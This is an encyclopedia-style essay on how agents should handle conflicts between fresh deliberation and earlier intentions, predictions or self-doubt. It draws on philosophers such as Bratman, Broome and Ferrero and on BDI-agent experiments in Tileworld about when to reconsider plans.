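# When deliberation conflicts with an agent's earlier commitments or beliefs about itself

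## The conflict, and three ways to respond to it

People who reason about what to do or believe already have plans, expectations about their own conduct, and opinions about how well they think. Sometimes their reasoning leads to a conclusion that conflicts with these. Someone may decide to do something that an earlier plan ruled out, choose one option after confidently predicting they would choose the other, or reach a view while suspecting that they reasoned poorly. Philosophers of action, epistemologists, decision theorists and logicians who study how beliefs should change have worked on parts of this problem, and they disagree about what a reasonable person does next.

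Ana, for example, resolved some weeks ago to refuse late-night work. She predicts that she will refuse the next request, and she believes that she keeps her resolutions. Tonight at ten, a colleague asks her to help finish a bid due in the morning. Ana thinks it over. The bid matters, the colleague has covered for her before, and Ana has little to do tomorrow, so she concludes that she should accept.

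### What Ana has in mind

Ana is deliberating tonight, which means she is reasoning in order to settle a question. People can deliberate about what to believe or about what to do, and Ana is doing the second. Chevarie-Cossette (2020), in *Sceptical Deliberations*, defines this practical deliberation as deciding what to do on the basis of reasons. The questions "shall I accept?", "should I accept?" and "will I accept?" are easy to mix up. To answer the first is to make a decision, whereas an answer to either of the others is a belief. So far Ana has only answered "should I accept?". People usually ask that question in order to decide, and her decision to accept will normally follow in a moment, but it is a further step.

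When an agent decides to do something, it forms an intention, a settled commitment to act that guides further planning. Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* summarises Michael Bratman's influential account, on which intentions result from deliberation and then narrow later deliberation, because the agent stops considering options that do not fit them. For example, someone who plans to cook pasta on Saturday thinks about where to buy the ingredients and ignores music shops.

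Ana's resolution is an intention of a special sort. Holton, in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, defines resolutions as intentions that serve in part to defeat contrary inclinations the agent fears having later. Holton's own example is a person who wants to work this evening, knows that other things will be more tempting by then, and decides now in order to protect the present judgement. Ana formed hers for nights like this one. What she faces tonight, though, is a contrary judgement and not just a contrary desire, which makes it harder to wave away. The two are not always easy to separate, since, as Holton notes, a growing desire can alter a person's judgement of what is best. ("Commitment" covers intentions, plans and resolutions alike.)

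Philosophers use "believe" to mean taking something to be true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), this need not involve active reflection. Ana believes that she will refuse late-night work even while she is thinking about lunch. This kind of belief is all or nothing, whereas credence comes in degrees. Titelbaum, in *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief*, uses "credence" interchangeably with "degree of belief" and "degree of confidence". Philosophers usually put it on a scale from 0 (full disbelief) to 1 (full belief). This afternoon, Ana's credence that she would refuse might have been 0.9.

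Ana's beliefs that she will refuse and that she keeps her resolutions are self-beliefs, but neither is about another belief. Ana has also been up since five, and she believes that her judgement is poor when she is this tired, so she doubts whether her belief that she should accept is rational. A belief about one's own beliefs, such as a belief about whether they are rational, is a higher-order belief. Higher-order beliefs are one kind of self-belief, and they raise problems of their own.

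### Four clashes

Ana's earlier resolution to refuse can conflict with a new decision to accept, or with a judgment that she should accept. If she decides to accept while still intending to refuse, she has contradictory intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) includes these, along with contradictory beliefs, among the standard cases of incoherence. If she has only judged that she should accept, and still intends to refuse, her incoherence is practical akrasia, which is believing that one ought, all things considered, to do something and not intending to do it.

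Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, distinguishes predicting from deciding by the reasons that bear on each. One player may predict losing a match on the evidence that the opponent is better, while another may decide to throw the match because they see a reason to lose. Both expect to lose, but the first has answered the question of whether they will lose and the second the question of whether to lose. Ana's prediction rests on evidence, chiefly her record of keeping resolutions, while her conclusion rests on the merits of helping with the bid. She cannot go by both, because she will refuse if she goes by the evidence and accept if she goes by her reasons for acting.

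Hieronymi calls a case happy when people predict that they will do what they would have themselves do, and unhappy when they predict that they will do something else. The usual example of an unhappy case is Professor Procrastinate, who has strong reason to write a review but predicts, knowing himself, that he will not. Ana's case is unusual because it was happy until tonight. She was confident that her resolve would hold, but then she changed her mind about what she should do, and the same prediction on the same evidence became a prediction that she would do the wrong thing. Her reliability is now an obstacle to doing what she thinks she should.

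The clash between Ana's conclusion and her doubt about her own judgement is different again, because both beliefs can be true. She may reason badly when tired and still be right that she should accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* gives a parallel example in the remark "There is a cat in the distance and I am severely near-sighted". The two halves are consistent, and anyone else could say the same about the speaker without oddity, but something is wrong if the speaker is relying on eyesight for the cat. The same entry describes a doctor who diagnoses an embolism and then learns from someone else that she has not slept for 36 hours. She has learned nothing new about the patient, but she still seems to be under some pressure to lower her confidence and check her work. A test for logical contradiction would miss this kind of clash, which Ana would face even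 if she had never made a resolution.

The remaining clash is between what deliberation presupposes and what the agent believes in theory. *On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism* starts from Derk Pereboom's definition of deliberation as an active process of figuring out what to do from among mutually incompatible alternatives, and adds that a rational deliberator's beliefs must be consistent where they are salient to the deliberation. Chevarie-Cossette imagines Cate, a juror at Cannes who is choosing between two films for the Palme d'Or. Once she comes to believe that one of them is ineligible, she can no longer deliberate rationally about which should win. Suppose that Ana believes, as some determinists do, that nobody ever has more than one option open to them. If deliberating involves assuming that she could either accept or refuse, then she assumes in practice what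 she rejects in theory. She would have this problem every time she made a choice, even when her resolution, prediction and decision all agreed.

Hieronymi gives good reason to distinguish this conflict from the clash between decision and prediction. The two are easy to confuse because being sure of what one will do can feel like having no alternative. But a person may be certain of marrying their partner and still know that the wedding depends on their own decision. An outcome can also be uncertain without depending on a decision, as when someone has a genetic condition with a 30 per cent chance of developing into a terminal illness whatever they decide. Ana's record makes it likely that she will refuse, but whether she does still depends on what she decides.

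### Inconsistency at one time and change over time

Ana intended to refuse last month. If she intends to accept tonight, and no longer intends to refuse, she has changed her mind, which is not inconsistent. Her intentions contradict each other only if she has both at once. People who talk about agents "contradicting themselves" often fail to distinguish these two cases.

Whether rationality also restricts how attitudes change over time is a matter of dispute. Heinzelmann, in *Rationality is not coherence*, sets out a norm of John Broome's called Persistence of Intention. Suppose a person intends something at an earlier time, and no cancelling event occurs in between. Then at the later time, rationality requires the person either still to intend it or to be considering whether to do it. Heinzelmann's illustration is a dieter who forms the intention at lunch to skip dessert at dinner. If by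 dinner the intention has simply lapsed, the dieter has violated the norm. If the dieter reopens the question, there is no violation, and considering the question is itself one of Broome's cancelling events. Ana thought it over, so by this norm she has done nothing wrong. (Reopening the question is reconsideration, which is not yet revision, since she might have thought it over and stuck to refusing.)

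Ferrero (2014), in *Diachronic Structural Rationality*, doubts that the structure of a mind imposes much more than this over time. An intention may last simply because at each moment the person still sees most reason to carry it out, in which case its stability needs no rule of its own. The most important demand Ferrero does find is modest. It forbids people to discard an attitude they have retained when they do not even suspect that their memory has distorted it or that they were badly placed to form it. Ana would break this rule if she dropped her resolution without a thought. If she weighed the request first, she has a better defence, though she may still have weighed it badly.

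Some criticisms concern the change itself. In Holton's terms, a person who abandons one restaurant for another because of a new desire is at most fickle. Weakness of will is the unreasonable revision of a resolution in response to the inclinations it was meant to defeat. Revising a resolution is sometimes reasonable. Someone who resolves for a trivial reason to go two days without water, and is desperately thirsty after one, would merely be stubborn to persist. Ana could be coherent at every moment of the evening and still be weak-willed if her change of mind was unreasonable.

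Ana could also break her resolution without changing her mind. Schwenkler, in *How Temptation Works*, describes someone who sets aside a morning to finish a section of a paper before a class at noon. The morning goes to coffee, emails and reformatting the bibliography, each of them "just" a short break, and by noon there is one new paragraph and a footnote. The person never gives up the decision to write. Similarly, if Ana answered a single work email at eleven at night, telling herself that it did not really count as work, she would be acting against a resolution she still held.

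### Revise, deny or tolerate

An agent in one of these clashes can revise one of the attitudes so that they fit together, deny that deliberation produced the clashing attitude, or tolerate the clash and keep both.

Ana can revise either attitude. She can drop the resolution and tell her colleague yes, or she can keep it and discard her new conclusion. She may reflect that she made the resolution to deal with requests like this one, and that she should have expected to meet a plausible case for an exception at ten at night. Either revision restores coherence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the incoherence typically lies in the combination, and people can recognise it while disagreeing about which part is at fault. Its example is Ravi, who believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal might think only the second belief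 is well supported, and an anarcho-capitalist only the first, but they can agree that Ravi should not hold both.

Revising one attitude tends to lead to revising others. If Ana drops the resolution, she loses much of her evidence that she will refuse, because that prediction rested largely on her having resolved to. She also has a new counterexample to her belief that she keeps her resolutions. If she discards the conclusion because she is tired, she conveniently ends its conflicts with the resolution, the prediction and the self-doubt all at once, but this does not show that the conclusion was wrong.

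People can also revise a prediction by changing the facts it rests on. Hieronymi's examples are Ulysses tying himself to the mast and a side bet that raises the stakes for finishing the review. Ana could text her acceptance now, before habit takes over. She could also concede to the prediction, as Procrastinate does if he declines the invitation to review. Expecting to refuse in the end, she would tell her colleague at once, while there is still time to find someone else.

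Someone who denies a conflict holds that one of its two sides never existed. If Ana is accused of having contradictory intentions, a defender may say that she has only judged that she should accept and has not yet decided to, although her judgement and her intention would still be mismatched. Denying a conflict with a prediction requires a bolder claim, that an agent who is still deciding has no credence that she will perform any of the acts she is deciding about (no "act credence"). On this view, once Ana began to deliberate, she no longer had a prediction that her decision could contradict. Denial has been most popular as a response to the conflict with theory. In *Determinist deliberations*, Levy describes opponents of Peter van Inwagen who answer his charge of inconsistency by offering other accounts of the belief in freedom that deliberation presupposes. One might go further and say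 that deliberation involves no such belief. Chevarie-Cossette does not think this rescues the sceptic about alternatives, but usefully distinguishes believing something from assuming it for practical purposes. For example, James decides to walk to work down Oxford Street on the assumption that it is open, without necessarily believing that it is.

Toleration is easiest to picture with Oedipus. The Oracle has told him that he will kill his father. If he cannot get around the prediction, Hieronymi suggests, the best he can do may be to "live in the contradiction" by resolving not to kill his father despite having strong reasons to expect that he will. Procrastinate, who can still decline the review, would be irresponsible to defy a prediction in this way. Ana tolerates her conflict with the prediction if she decides to accept but still expects, based on her record, to refuse.

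She can also stay confident that she should accept while judging that this confidence is probably unsupported. This is epistemic akrasia, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* uses the name "level-splitters" for philosophers who think it can be rational. On their view, Ana's beliefs about the request and about her own reasoning should each follow the evidence on that subject, even if the results do not match. Their critics find the resulting state of mind absurd. Contradictory intentions are even harder to tolerate, because Ana's colleague is waiting for an answer, and either answer will leave one intention unfulfilled.

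## Whether consistency says which attitude to give up

Ana intends to refuse late-night work but believes that she ought to accept tonight's request. Most philosophers agree that something is wrong with this combination, but they disagree about whether coherence alone determines which attitude she should give up. Much of the disagreement is about where to put the word "requires" when stating the coherence rule.

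### Wide and narrow scope

Broome (2007), in *Requirements*, gives the example of jumping from a plane. Survival requires the whole conditional "if you jump, you have a parachute" to be true. It doesn't require you to have a parachute, because you can also survive by staying on the plane. People still put the "must" in the second half of the sentence when they say that anyone who jumps must have a parachute to survive.

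Philosophers can formulate a requirement of rationality with narrow or wide scope. A narrow-scope requirement has the form "if A, then rationality requires B", so once A is true, a person can satisfy it only by making B true. A wide-scope requirement has the form "rationality requires that (if A then B)". As Worsnip (2015) explains in *Narrow-scoping for wide-scopers*, a person can satisfy it either by making A false or by making B true.

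The standard case involves means and ends. Suppose, as in the example from Broome's *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, that the Queen intends to catch a plane at ten in the morning, believes she will miss it unless she is awake at six, and believes she will be awake then only if she intends to be. (If she thought she would wake up anyway, she would not need to intend it.) On the narrow reading, rationality requires her to intend to be awake at six. On the wide reading, she can also satisfy the requirement by giving up her intention to catch the plane or by changing her mind about how early she has to wake.

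The demand to intend what one believes one ought to do works the same way. On the narrow reading, if Ana believes she ought to accept, rationality requires her to intend to accept. Since she cannot coherently also intend to refuse, she must give up her resolution to refuse. On the wide reading, rationality requires that (if she believes she ought to accept, she intends to accept). She can meet this requirement by forming the intention or by dropping the belief, and it does not determine which she should do.

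Broome proves that exactly the same people are fully rational on both readings, so asking who counts as irrational cannot decide between them. Suppose Ana satisfies the wide requirement. Then either she lacks the belief, in which case the narrow requirement doesn't apply to her, or she has both the belief and the intention, in which case she satisfies the narrow requirement too. Conversely, anyone who does not violate the narrow requirement satisfies the wide one.

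Broome's main argument for wide scope is that narrow requirements can be impossible to satisfy together. Suppose someone believes both that she ought to do something and that she ought not to do it. Narrow requirements would have her intend to do it and intend not to do it, but rationality also forbids contradictory intentions. A defender of narrow scope might answer that some conflict is to be expected because she is already irrational. But rationality should then require her to stop being irrational. She can do that only by dropping one of the two beliefs, and the narrow requirements do not concern those beliefs.

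Ana faces a similar conflict even without contradictory beliefs. She intends to refuse, and she knows that to refuse she must tell her colleague no. She must therefore intend to say no under the narrow means-end requirement, but yes under the narrow requirement to follow her judgement. A defender could make only the second requirement narrow, but would then have to explain why the requirement on judgements is narrow and the one on plans is not.

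Wide scope also has an awkward consequence, which Broome illustrates with traffic law. British law requires people in Britain to drive on the left. On a wide-scope reading, it requires everyone everywhere to drive on the left if they are in Britain, so a woman asleep in Lisbon is complying with it. It is more natural to say that she avoids the law, since it does not apply to her. Similarly, if Ana stops believing that she ought to accept, it is unclear whether she has complied with a requirement or merely escaped it. Broome thinks that, on balance, the requirements of rationality have wide scope, but he does not claim to have settled the matter for every conditional requirement.

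### Which way reasoning runs

Niko Kolodny objects to wide scope on the ground that reasoning runs in only one direction. Ana can reason from "I ought to accept" to an intention to accept, but she cannot sensibly reason from "I don't intend to accept" to "it isn't true that I ought to". Under the wide-scope requirement, however, forming the intention and giving up the belief are equally good ways to comply. Kolodny concludes that at least some requirements on how people reason, as distinct from requirements on the states they end up in, have narrow scope.

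Broome accepts that the two directions differ but denies that narrow scope explains why. Ana's mistake in the second piece of reasoning is to give up a belief *because* she lacks an intention. This "because" describes what she bases the change on, which a plain if-then statement cannot express, wherever one puts "requires". One remedy is to keep the wide-scope requirement and add a separate rule about basing. Broome later adopted such a rule, a "basing prohibition" against using one's lack of an intention to do something as grounds for rejecting the belief that one ought to do it.

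Broome's diagnosis fits Ana's case better than Kolodny's does. She would be reasoning badly if she thought, "I've resolved to refuse, so it can't be true that I should accept." But it would be reasonable for her to drop her judgement because she thinks she is too tired to trust it, since she would be responding to evidence about its reliability. The ban on basing rules out the first argument for keeping her resolution, but it doesn't require her to give the resolution up.

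Some of the appeal of narrow scope comes from how people talk. A friend might tell Ana, "If you think you should do it, you have to say yes." Many defenders of wide scope insist that such remarks express wide-scope claims despite appearances. Worsnip separates what these remarks mean from what rationality requires. The friend's remark may well be narrow-scope, and Ana could still be rational if she responded by changing her mind about what she should do.

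### Whether there is any reason to be coherent

Kolodny also doubts that people have any reason to be coherent as such. This doubt is connected with bootstrapping, a problem in which an attitude seems to create its own justification. In Holton's example, a person resolves, for a trivial reason, to go two days without water. Suppose he believes he will manage it only if he leaves his water bottle at home. If the means-end requirement has narrow scope, and people always have a reason to do what rationality requires, then he has a reason to leave the bottle at home. It is hard to believe that he could acquire this reason merely by forming a foolish intention.

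Intentions can affect what people have reason to do by changing the facts. If Ana had promised the evening to someone else because of her resolution, that promise would count against accepting. The objection is to the idea that an intention counts by itself, however unwise it was.

Wide scope removes the problem in the water case. Any reason the thirsty man has to be coherent is a reason to avoid intending the end without intending the means, and he can do that by having a drink. Kolodny, who thinks some of the requirements are narrow, rejects the other assumption, that people have reasons to conform to them. On this view, Ana feels pressure because she believes she ought to accept, which makes it seem to her that she has reason to accept. She has no further reason to match her intentions to her beliefs.

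Broome does not rule this out, because a source of requirements need not be a source of reasons. For example, Catholicism requires people to abstain from meat on Fridays, but someone can report this requirement without implying that anyone has a reason to follow it. Broome therefore treats whether rationality gives people reasons as a genuine question.

If consistency does not determine which attitude to give up, perhaps philosophers can do without coherence requirements. People who responded correctly to their reasons and evidence might never be incoherent, in which case incoherence would matter only as a sign that someone had responded incorrectly. Worsnip argues against this with cases in which evidence is misleading about what it supports. Suppose a detective's clues strongly support the butler's guilt, but an eminent forensic expert mistakenly tells her that clues of this kind prove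 nothing. The expert's testimony supports believing that the clues do not show the butler did it. If the detective follows her evidence on both questions, she will be epistemically akratic. To be coherent, she has to go against her evidence on at least one of them.

The argument works only if the clues still support the butler's guilt after the expert has spoken, which some epistemologists deny. If Worsnip is right, a person can respond perfectly to the evidence and still be incoherent, so coherence is a separate demand. But this does not answer Kolodny's doubt and arguably strengthens it, since it is unclear why the detective should want coherence if it means going against her evidence.

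Worsnip's *What is (In)coherence?* explains incoherence without appealing to reasons. On this account, attitudes are incoherent when part of what it is to have them is that anyone who holds them together is disposed to give up at least one under conditions of full transparency. Ana may keep both her resolution and her judgement while she is busy thinking about the bid, but once she has both clearly in view, she will tend to give up one. This account explains how she can be sure that something has to change without knowing what, because the disposition is to give up at least one attitude and not any particular one.

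### Requirements across time

Ana's resolution is also several weeks older than her judgement, and perhaps that should count in its favour. Ferrero (2012), in *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality*, rejects the simplest rule of this kind, that people who intended earlier to do something ought to intend it now. He objects that the rule bootstraps, because it would bind people to old intentions whatever they now thought of the grounds for them.

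Wide scope does not help here. The thirsty man could escape by dropping his intention, but Ana cannot undo the fact that she resolved to refuse. Altner (2021), in *A counterfactual account of diachronic structural rationality*, makes this point about Persistence of Intention, Broome's norm against letting an intention simply lapse. Once Ana has formed the intention and nothing has cancelled it, she can comply only by still intending to refuse or by reconsidering. The norm avoids bootstrapping because she can comply just by reopening the question, even without a good reason.

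Broome was already this permissive in *Are intentions reasons?* (2001), which argues that people can repudiate an intention without a reason. While a person has an intention, it limits what else they can coherently intend, but they may still change their mind.

In *Minimalism about Intention*, Tenenbaum argues that people do not even need to repudiate the old intention. In one example, a driver decides to take the left branch at a fork, although both branches are equally good, then turns right for no particular reason and gets home just as well. A harder case is Larry, who is choosing between being a professional footballer and being a stay-at-home father. He thinks neither life is better, and a difference of $200 would not make him prefer one. He decides on football, spends $200 on a ball and net, and the next day calls the Barcelona manager to quit.

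Larry seems foolish, but Tenenbaum argues that this is not because he dropped an intention. In a variation, Larry mishears a phone call and believes that the team has dropped him, so he reasonably gives up on football. He then learns of the mistake and decides to stay at home anyway. He seems just as foolish as in the first case, even though he had a good reason to abandon his original intention. Tenenbaum suspects that we imagine Larry switching again and again, at $200 a time, until he is broke. That would be irrational, but it does not follow that one switch is, just as accepting one drink at a party may be fine even though accepting every drink is a bad idea.

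Altner thinks repeated switching reveals a missing requirement. Paula, based on a student described by Sartre, must choose in occupied France between joining the Free French and looking after her mother. In the morning she decides to join. By evening she regrets leaving her mother, reconsiders and decides to stay. The next day she feels she is betraying her political ideals and reconsiders again, and she keeps switching until she has lost the chance to do either. She never violates Persistence of Intention, because she reconsiders every time. Tenenbaum could reply that Paula's mistake is ending up with neither of two things she values, which we can criticise without calling any single change of mind irrational. This is a good reply, though it gives Paula little help in deciding which change of mind to stick with.

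Altner's own rule does help. Under this rule, people should reconsider an intention in light of new information if and only if that information would have changed their overall assessment when they first deliberated. Paula knew from the start that leaving her mother would be painful, so her regret that evening is no reason to reconsider, though a sudden collapse in her mother's health could be. People who anticipate more when they form an intention therefore have fewer grounds for reconsidering it later.

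Ferrero proposes a rule that depends less on the past. It applies to people who have limited time and energy to deliberate, have kept an intention in memory, and believe that they remember it correctly and that it is still warranted. They should keep the intention unless they adopt an alternative they consider equally well supported. They can judge whether it is still warranted without going through the original reasons again, by asking whether they are in a better position to deliberate now than when they formed it. Forgetting the intention does not violate the rule, because the rule concerns only the attitudes people have now.

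Ferrero's exception for equally good alternatives conflicts with Michael Bratman's rule, which makes it irrational to abandon an intention while continuously regarding one's grounds for it as adequate. That rule would count against Larry's switch. Ferrero replies that if the options are still evenly matched once the costs of switching are included, sticking to the old plan merely because of what one has spent is the sunk-cost fallacy. Frequent switching may be wasteful, but that supports a general policy of constancy, not a requirement in every case.

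Ferrero also proposes that people engaged in an activity that takes time should believe that, as long as they remain able to continue, they will keep seeing the point of it until it is finished. If Ana plans to avoid late-night work for a year but is sure that she will no longer approve of the plan by spring, she already fails to meet this requirement. She can give up the plan, or she may find grounds for expecting her approval to last. Ferrero treats the requirement as an ideal for ordinary people to approximate, often with the help of reminders and habits.

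Tonight Ana does not regard her options as evenly matched, so the dispute about ties does not settle what she should do. By Ferrero's test she has some reason to trust the resolution, because she is more tired now than when she made it. But the rule is conditional, so it does not require her to keep the resolution if she no longer believes it is warranted. Under Altner's rule, the answer depends on what she took into account several weeks ago. If she expected urgent bids and deserving colleagues and resolved to refuse anyway, she should not have reopened the question. If she never considered that she might owe someone a favour, and doing so would have changed her assessment, she was right to think again.

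## When to reopen a settled intention

Altner and Ferrero give Ana rules for deciding whether to reopen her resolution, but the rules take some effort to apply. She has to recall what she considered several weeks ago, or judge whether she was better placed to deliberate then. If she did this for every request, her resolution would save her little time. People with limited time need a quicker way to tell which settled questions are worth reconsidering.

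Cariani distinguishes when to reopen a settled intention from what to change once it is open. Suppose someone has bought train tickets and booked a hotel to see a musical in New York, and then a favourite artist announces a concert in Washington. Whether to consider the concert at all is a matter of reconsideration. If they consider it and choose it, they also have to cancel the hotel and sell the theatre tickets, which is a matter of revision.

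In *Revising Conflicting Intention Sets in BDI Agents*, Shapiro, Sardina and colleagues (2012) study how a program should revise its intentions, but take no position on when it should start. They describe a program that intends to buy a laptop and a printer with $1,700, but has picked an expensive laptop and may not be able to afford both. They would rather it switched to a cheaper laptop than gave up either purchase. When to start revising is the harder question for anyone short of time, because an agent has to answer it before it knows whether thinking again will do any good.

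### Why intentions should be stable

Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, gives two reasons why people form intentions in advance instead of deciding when the time comes. They often have little time to deliberate at the moment of action, and they need to coordinate with each other and with their own later activities. In Bratman's example, once a traveller has settled on flying home to San Francisco on Sunday evening, a spouse can arrange to meet the flight, and the traveller can work out how to get to the airport without wondering whether to go home at all. Both benefits disappear if the traveller keeps asking whether Sunday is the right day, so the default should be to leave a settled intention alone.

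New information sometimes overrides the default. If people come to believe that they cannot do what they intend, they have to reconsider. Leask, in *GROVE*, gives the example of a Mars rover that sets out to collect an interesting rock and discovers that it is the tip of an enormous buried boulder. Other information gives no reason to reconsider, as when someone learns of a further advantage of the plan they already have. The difficult cases lie in between. Bratman imagines someone who has chosen a play over a piano concert and finds at the theatre that the tickets are affordable but cost more than expected. Or the theatre-goer might hear on the way there about a string quartet playing the same evening.

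Donald Davidson compared an intention to an interim report, based on what the agent knows so far. On this view, the theatre-goer has no reason to stick with the play if it no longer looks like the best option. Bratman thinks this leaves out the effort of reconsidering. The theatre-goer would have to stop and compare the evening's options, and may have arranged other things around the play. Suppose thinking again would lead them to prefer the quartet, but by too little to be worth the trouble. They can then reasonably watch the play, even though they would reasonably have chosen the quartet if deciding from scratch.

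They can't work all this out at the theatre door, however, because deciding whether to reconsider also takes time. Bratman observes that people mostly rely on habits, such as noticing large surprises and ignoring small ones, and proposes judging the habits instead. Leaving an intention alone out of habit is reasonable if the habit itself is reasonable, meaning that its expected long-run effect on satisfying the person's rational desires is good enough. Part of that effect comes through other people, since friends are more willing to plan lunch with someone who rarely reopens such plans. A writer can also justify early sacrifices for a book more easily if they know they won't reconsider the project at every setback.

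A good habit sometimes gives a bad result, and Bratman accepts that following it can still be reasonable in such a case. This position is open to an objection that J. J. C. Smart made to rule utilitarianism, the view that people should follow the rules with the best consequences. If someone accepts a rule only for its consequences and can see that breaking it this time would be better, following it looks like "rule-worship". Similarly, a theatre-goer who could plainly see that reconsidering was worthwhile would be foolish to go in merely because sticking to plans is usually best.

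Bratman responds by limiting what the habits cover. He holds that people must reconsider if it is obvious to them that doing so would be worthwhile and they have no special reason to distrust their own judgement. The case for accepting may look obvious to Ana tonight, but she already doubts her judgement because she is tired. She is therefore not obliged to reopen the question, and whether she may leave it closed depends on whether her habits are good.

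This limit is meant for people who reflect on both their habits and their individual choices. Bratman suggests that someone designing a machine could do without it, because the designer can simply install whichever strategy works best in the long run. (Edward McClennen would drop the limit for people too, in cases such as the toxin puzzle, where someone profits from intending to do what they will later have no reason to do.)

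### A filter with an override

The habits Bratman describes are rather vague, and a computer program needs something more exact. Bratman, Israel and Pollack proposed a design for such a program in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988). Their agent has beliefs, desires, a set of plans it has adopted and a library of recipes for getting things done. Its plans are usually incomplete. For example, it may plan to read a certain book today but still have to decide how to get a copy.

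One component, the means-end reasoner, generates ways to fill these gaps, such as going to the library or the bookshop. Another, the opportunity analyser, generates options when the agent's surroundings change. A compatibility filter then checks whether the agent could carry out each option along with its existing plans. The agent deliberates by weighing the compatible options against each other, and adds the one it chooses to its plans.

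The agent normally ignores options that are incompatible with its intentions. But while the filter checks an option, an override mechanism compares that option with a list of conditions for making an exception. If the option meets one of them, the agent suspends the conflicting intention and deliberates about both. It may still keep the original intention after reconsidering it.

The filter can be fairly crude. For example, it might reject any option that overlaps in time and place with something the agent already intends to do. Bratman and colleagues accept that filters may be "leaky", passing some options that conflict with the agent's plans, or "clogged", blocking some that don't conflict. Filtering needs to take much less computation than deliberation, since its purpose is to save computation.

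The override must also take less effort than deliberation. Otherwise, the agent could skip filtering and consider every option afresh. But an override that takes so little effort will make mistakes, which Bratman and colleagues illustrate with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie's first job of several is to fix a broken video display. It assumes that the picture tube has burned out, so it brings a new one and intends to install it.

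| What Rosie finds | What Rosie does | Was this the right policy here? |
|---|---|---|
| The contrast is turned right down | Reconsiders, and turns it up | Yes, this is much cheaper than a new tube |
| Repairing the old tube would be slightly better than replacing it | Reconsiders, and repairs it | No, the comparison cost more than the improvement was worth |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Reconsiders, and replaces it as planned | No, the deliberation changed nothing |
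| There is a spare tube on site, worse than the one Rosie brought | Installs its own tube without reconsidering | Yes |
| The spare is slightly better, and comparing them would be easy | Installs its own tube without reconsidering | No, Rosie missed a cheap improvement |
| The spare is slightly better, but comparing them would hold up important work | Installs its own tube without reconsidering | Yes |

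Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when it reconsiders in these situations and bold when it does not. An ideal override would make Rosie cautious only when the contrast is turned down or when the spare tube is slightly better and easy to compare. They argue that no design could achieve this every time. They add that if an override reopened a plan only when deliberation would produce a worthwhile change, the agent could adopt the new option at once without deliberating. This shows that a perfect override would make deliberation redundant, not that one is impossible. But if a quick check could always find the right answer, the problem would not have needed deliberation.

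Designers can still choose which mistakes to risk. Rosie should probably reconsider replacing a very expensive picture tube whenever it finds an alternative, though it will waste some time on old tubes that are not worth repairing. When two tubes are nearly the same, it should probably ignore the spare, though it will occasionally miss a better one. Reducing one kind of mistake makes the other more likely. Bratman and colleagues add that an agent might eventually adjust its own override, making it harder to trigger after too much fruitless deliberation and easier after too many missed opportunities.

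### Experiments in Tileworld

The 1988 design does not include a rule for when the override should operate. Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing the Tileworld*, supplied one for a simulated world in which an agent moves around a grid and pushes tiles into holes. Each hole is worth a number of points, and new holes appear while the agent is on its way to fill another. The set-up is an abstract version of a robot delivering messages in an office. In their rule, the agent reconsiders when

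points for the new hole − points for the current hole > v,

where v is a number that the experimenter chooses. A high v makes the agent bold. A negative v lets it consider even holes worth less than the current one, and with v at minus infinity it considers everything.

Once the agent reconsiders, it needs a way to compare the holes. One measure Pollack and Ringuette used divides a hole's points by the sum of the agent's distance to the hole and twice the distance from the hole to each tile needed to fill it. Suppose that v is 3 and the agent is heading for a six-point hole four steps away, which needs one tile lying one step from the hole. The value of this hole is 6 ÷ (4 + 2), or 1.

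Now a ten-point hole appears sixteen steps away, with a tile two steps from it. The gain of four points exceeds v, so the agent reconsiders. But the new hole's value is only 10 ÷ (16 + 4), or 0.5, so the agent carries on as before and the deliberation was wasted. Then an eight-point hole appears two steps away, with a tile one step from it. Its value is 8 ÷ (2 + 2), or 2, twice that of the current hole, but the agent never considers it because the gain is only two points. Lowering v to 1 would prevent the second mistake, but the agent would then deliberate more about distant holes.

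In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) used a simpler method, in which a clock determines when the agent reconsiders. They compared a cautious agent that reconsidered at every tick, one that reconsidered at longer intervals, and a bold one that reconsidered only after finishing what it was doing. Cariani reports that the bold agent did best when the world changed slowly, because it wasted no time on deliberation, while the cautious agent did best when the world changed very fast.

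The original Tileworld was not ideal for testing filtering, because the agent's goals were all of one kind and it had so little to deliberate about that avoiding deliberation could not save it much. Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* used a version in which the agent also had to refuel and stockpile tiles, and earned extra points for matching a tile's shape to a hole's. Pollack tested fourteen degrees of commitment at eleven rates of change, with 51 trials of each combination. Each trial lasted 80,000 clock ticks, and the agent could move one unit of distance per tick. The least committed agent stopped to assess every change it noticed, while the most committed one seldom reconsidered before completing a plan.

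The most committed agent was more effective at every rate of change, although the difference was not statistically significant at the slowest rate or the fastest. Its advantage grew as the world changed faster, reached a peak and then shrank. Pollack's explanation is that a slow world has few distractions and leaves plenty of time to think about them. As the pace increases, deliberation hurts performance more and filtering becomes more useful. At still higher speeds, the agent can complete only a small share of the available tasks, so it loses more by ignoring a good one.

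Kinny and Georgeff found that cautious agents do better when the world changes quickly, but in Pollack's experiments they never did. The difference may have to do with how long the agents took to plan. In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, Schut and Wooldridge varied this time, making each new plan take zero, one, two or four steps. They ran 25 trials of 15,000 steps on a 20-by-20 grid, with rates of change from 1 to 80. When planning took no time, the bold agent did better up to a rate of about 28, and the cautious agent did better beyond that. When planning took four steps, the cautious agent suffered most, because it made a new plan after every move. So a fast-changing world seems to favour constant reconsideration only if the agent can plan fast enough to keep up.

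Schut and Wooldridge also tested an adaptive agent, which decides when to reconsider. It divides its average distance from all the squares on the grid by the number of new holes it expects have appeared since it last deliberated. If the hole it is heading for is closer than the result, it keeps going. Otherwise it reconsiders. For example, with an average distance of ten and two new holes expected, the result is five, so the agent would carry on towards a hole three steps away. With four new holes expected, the result falls to 2.5, so it would reconsider.

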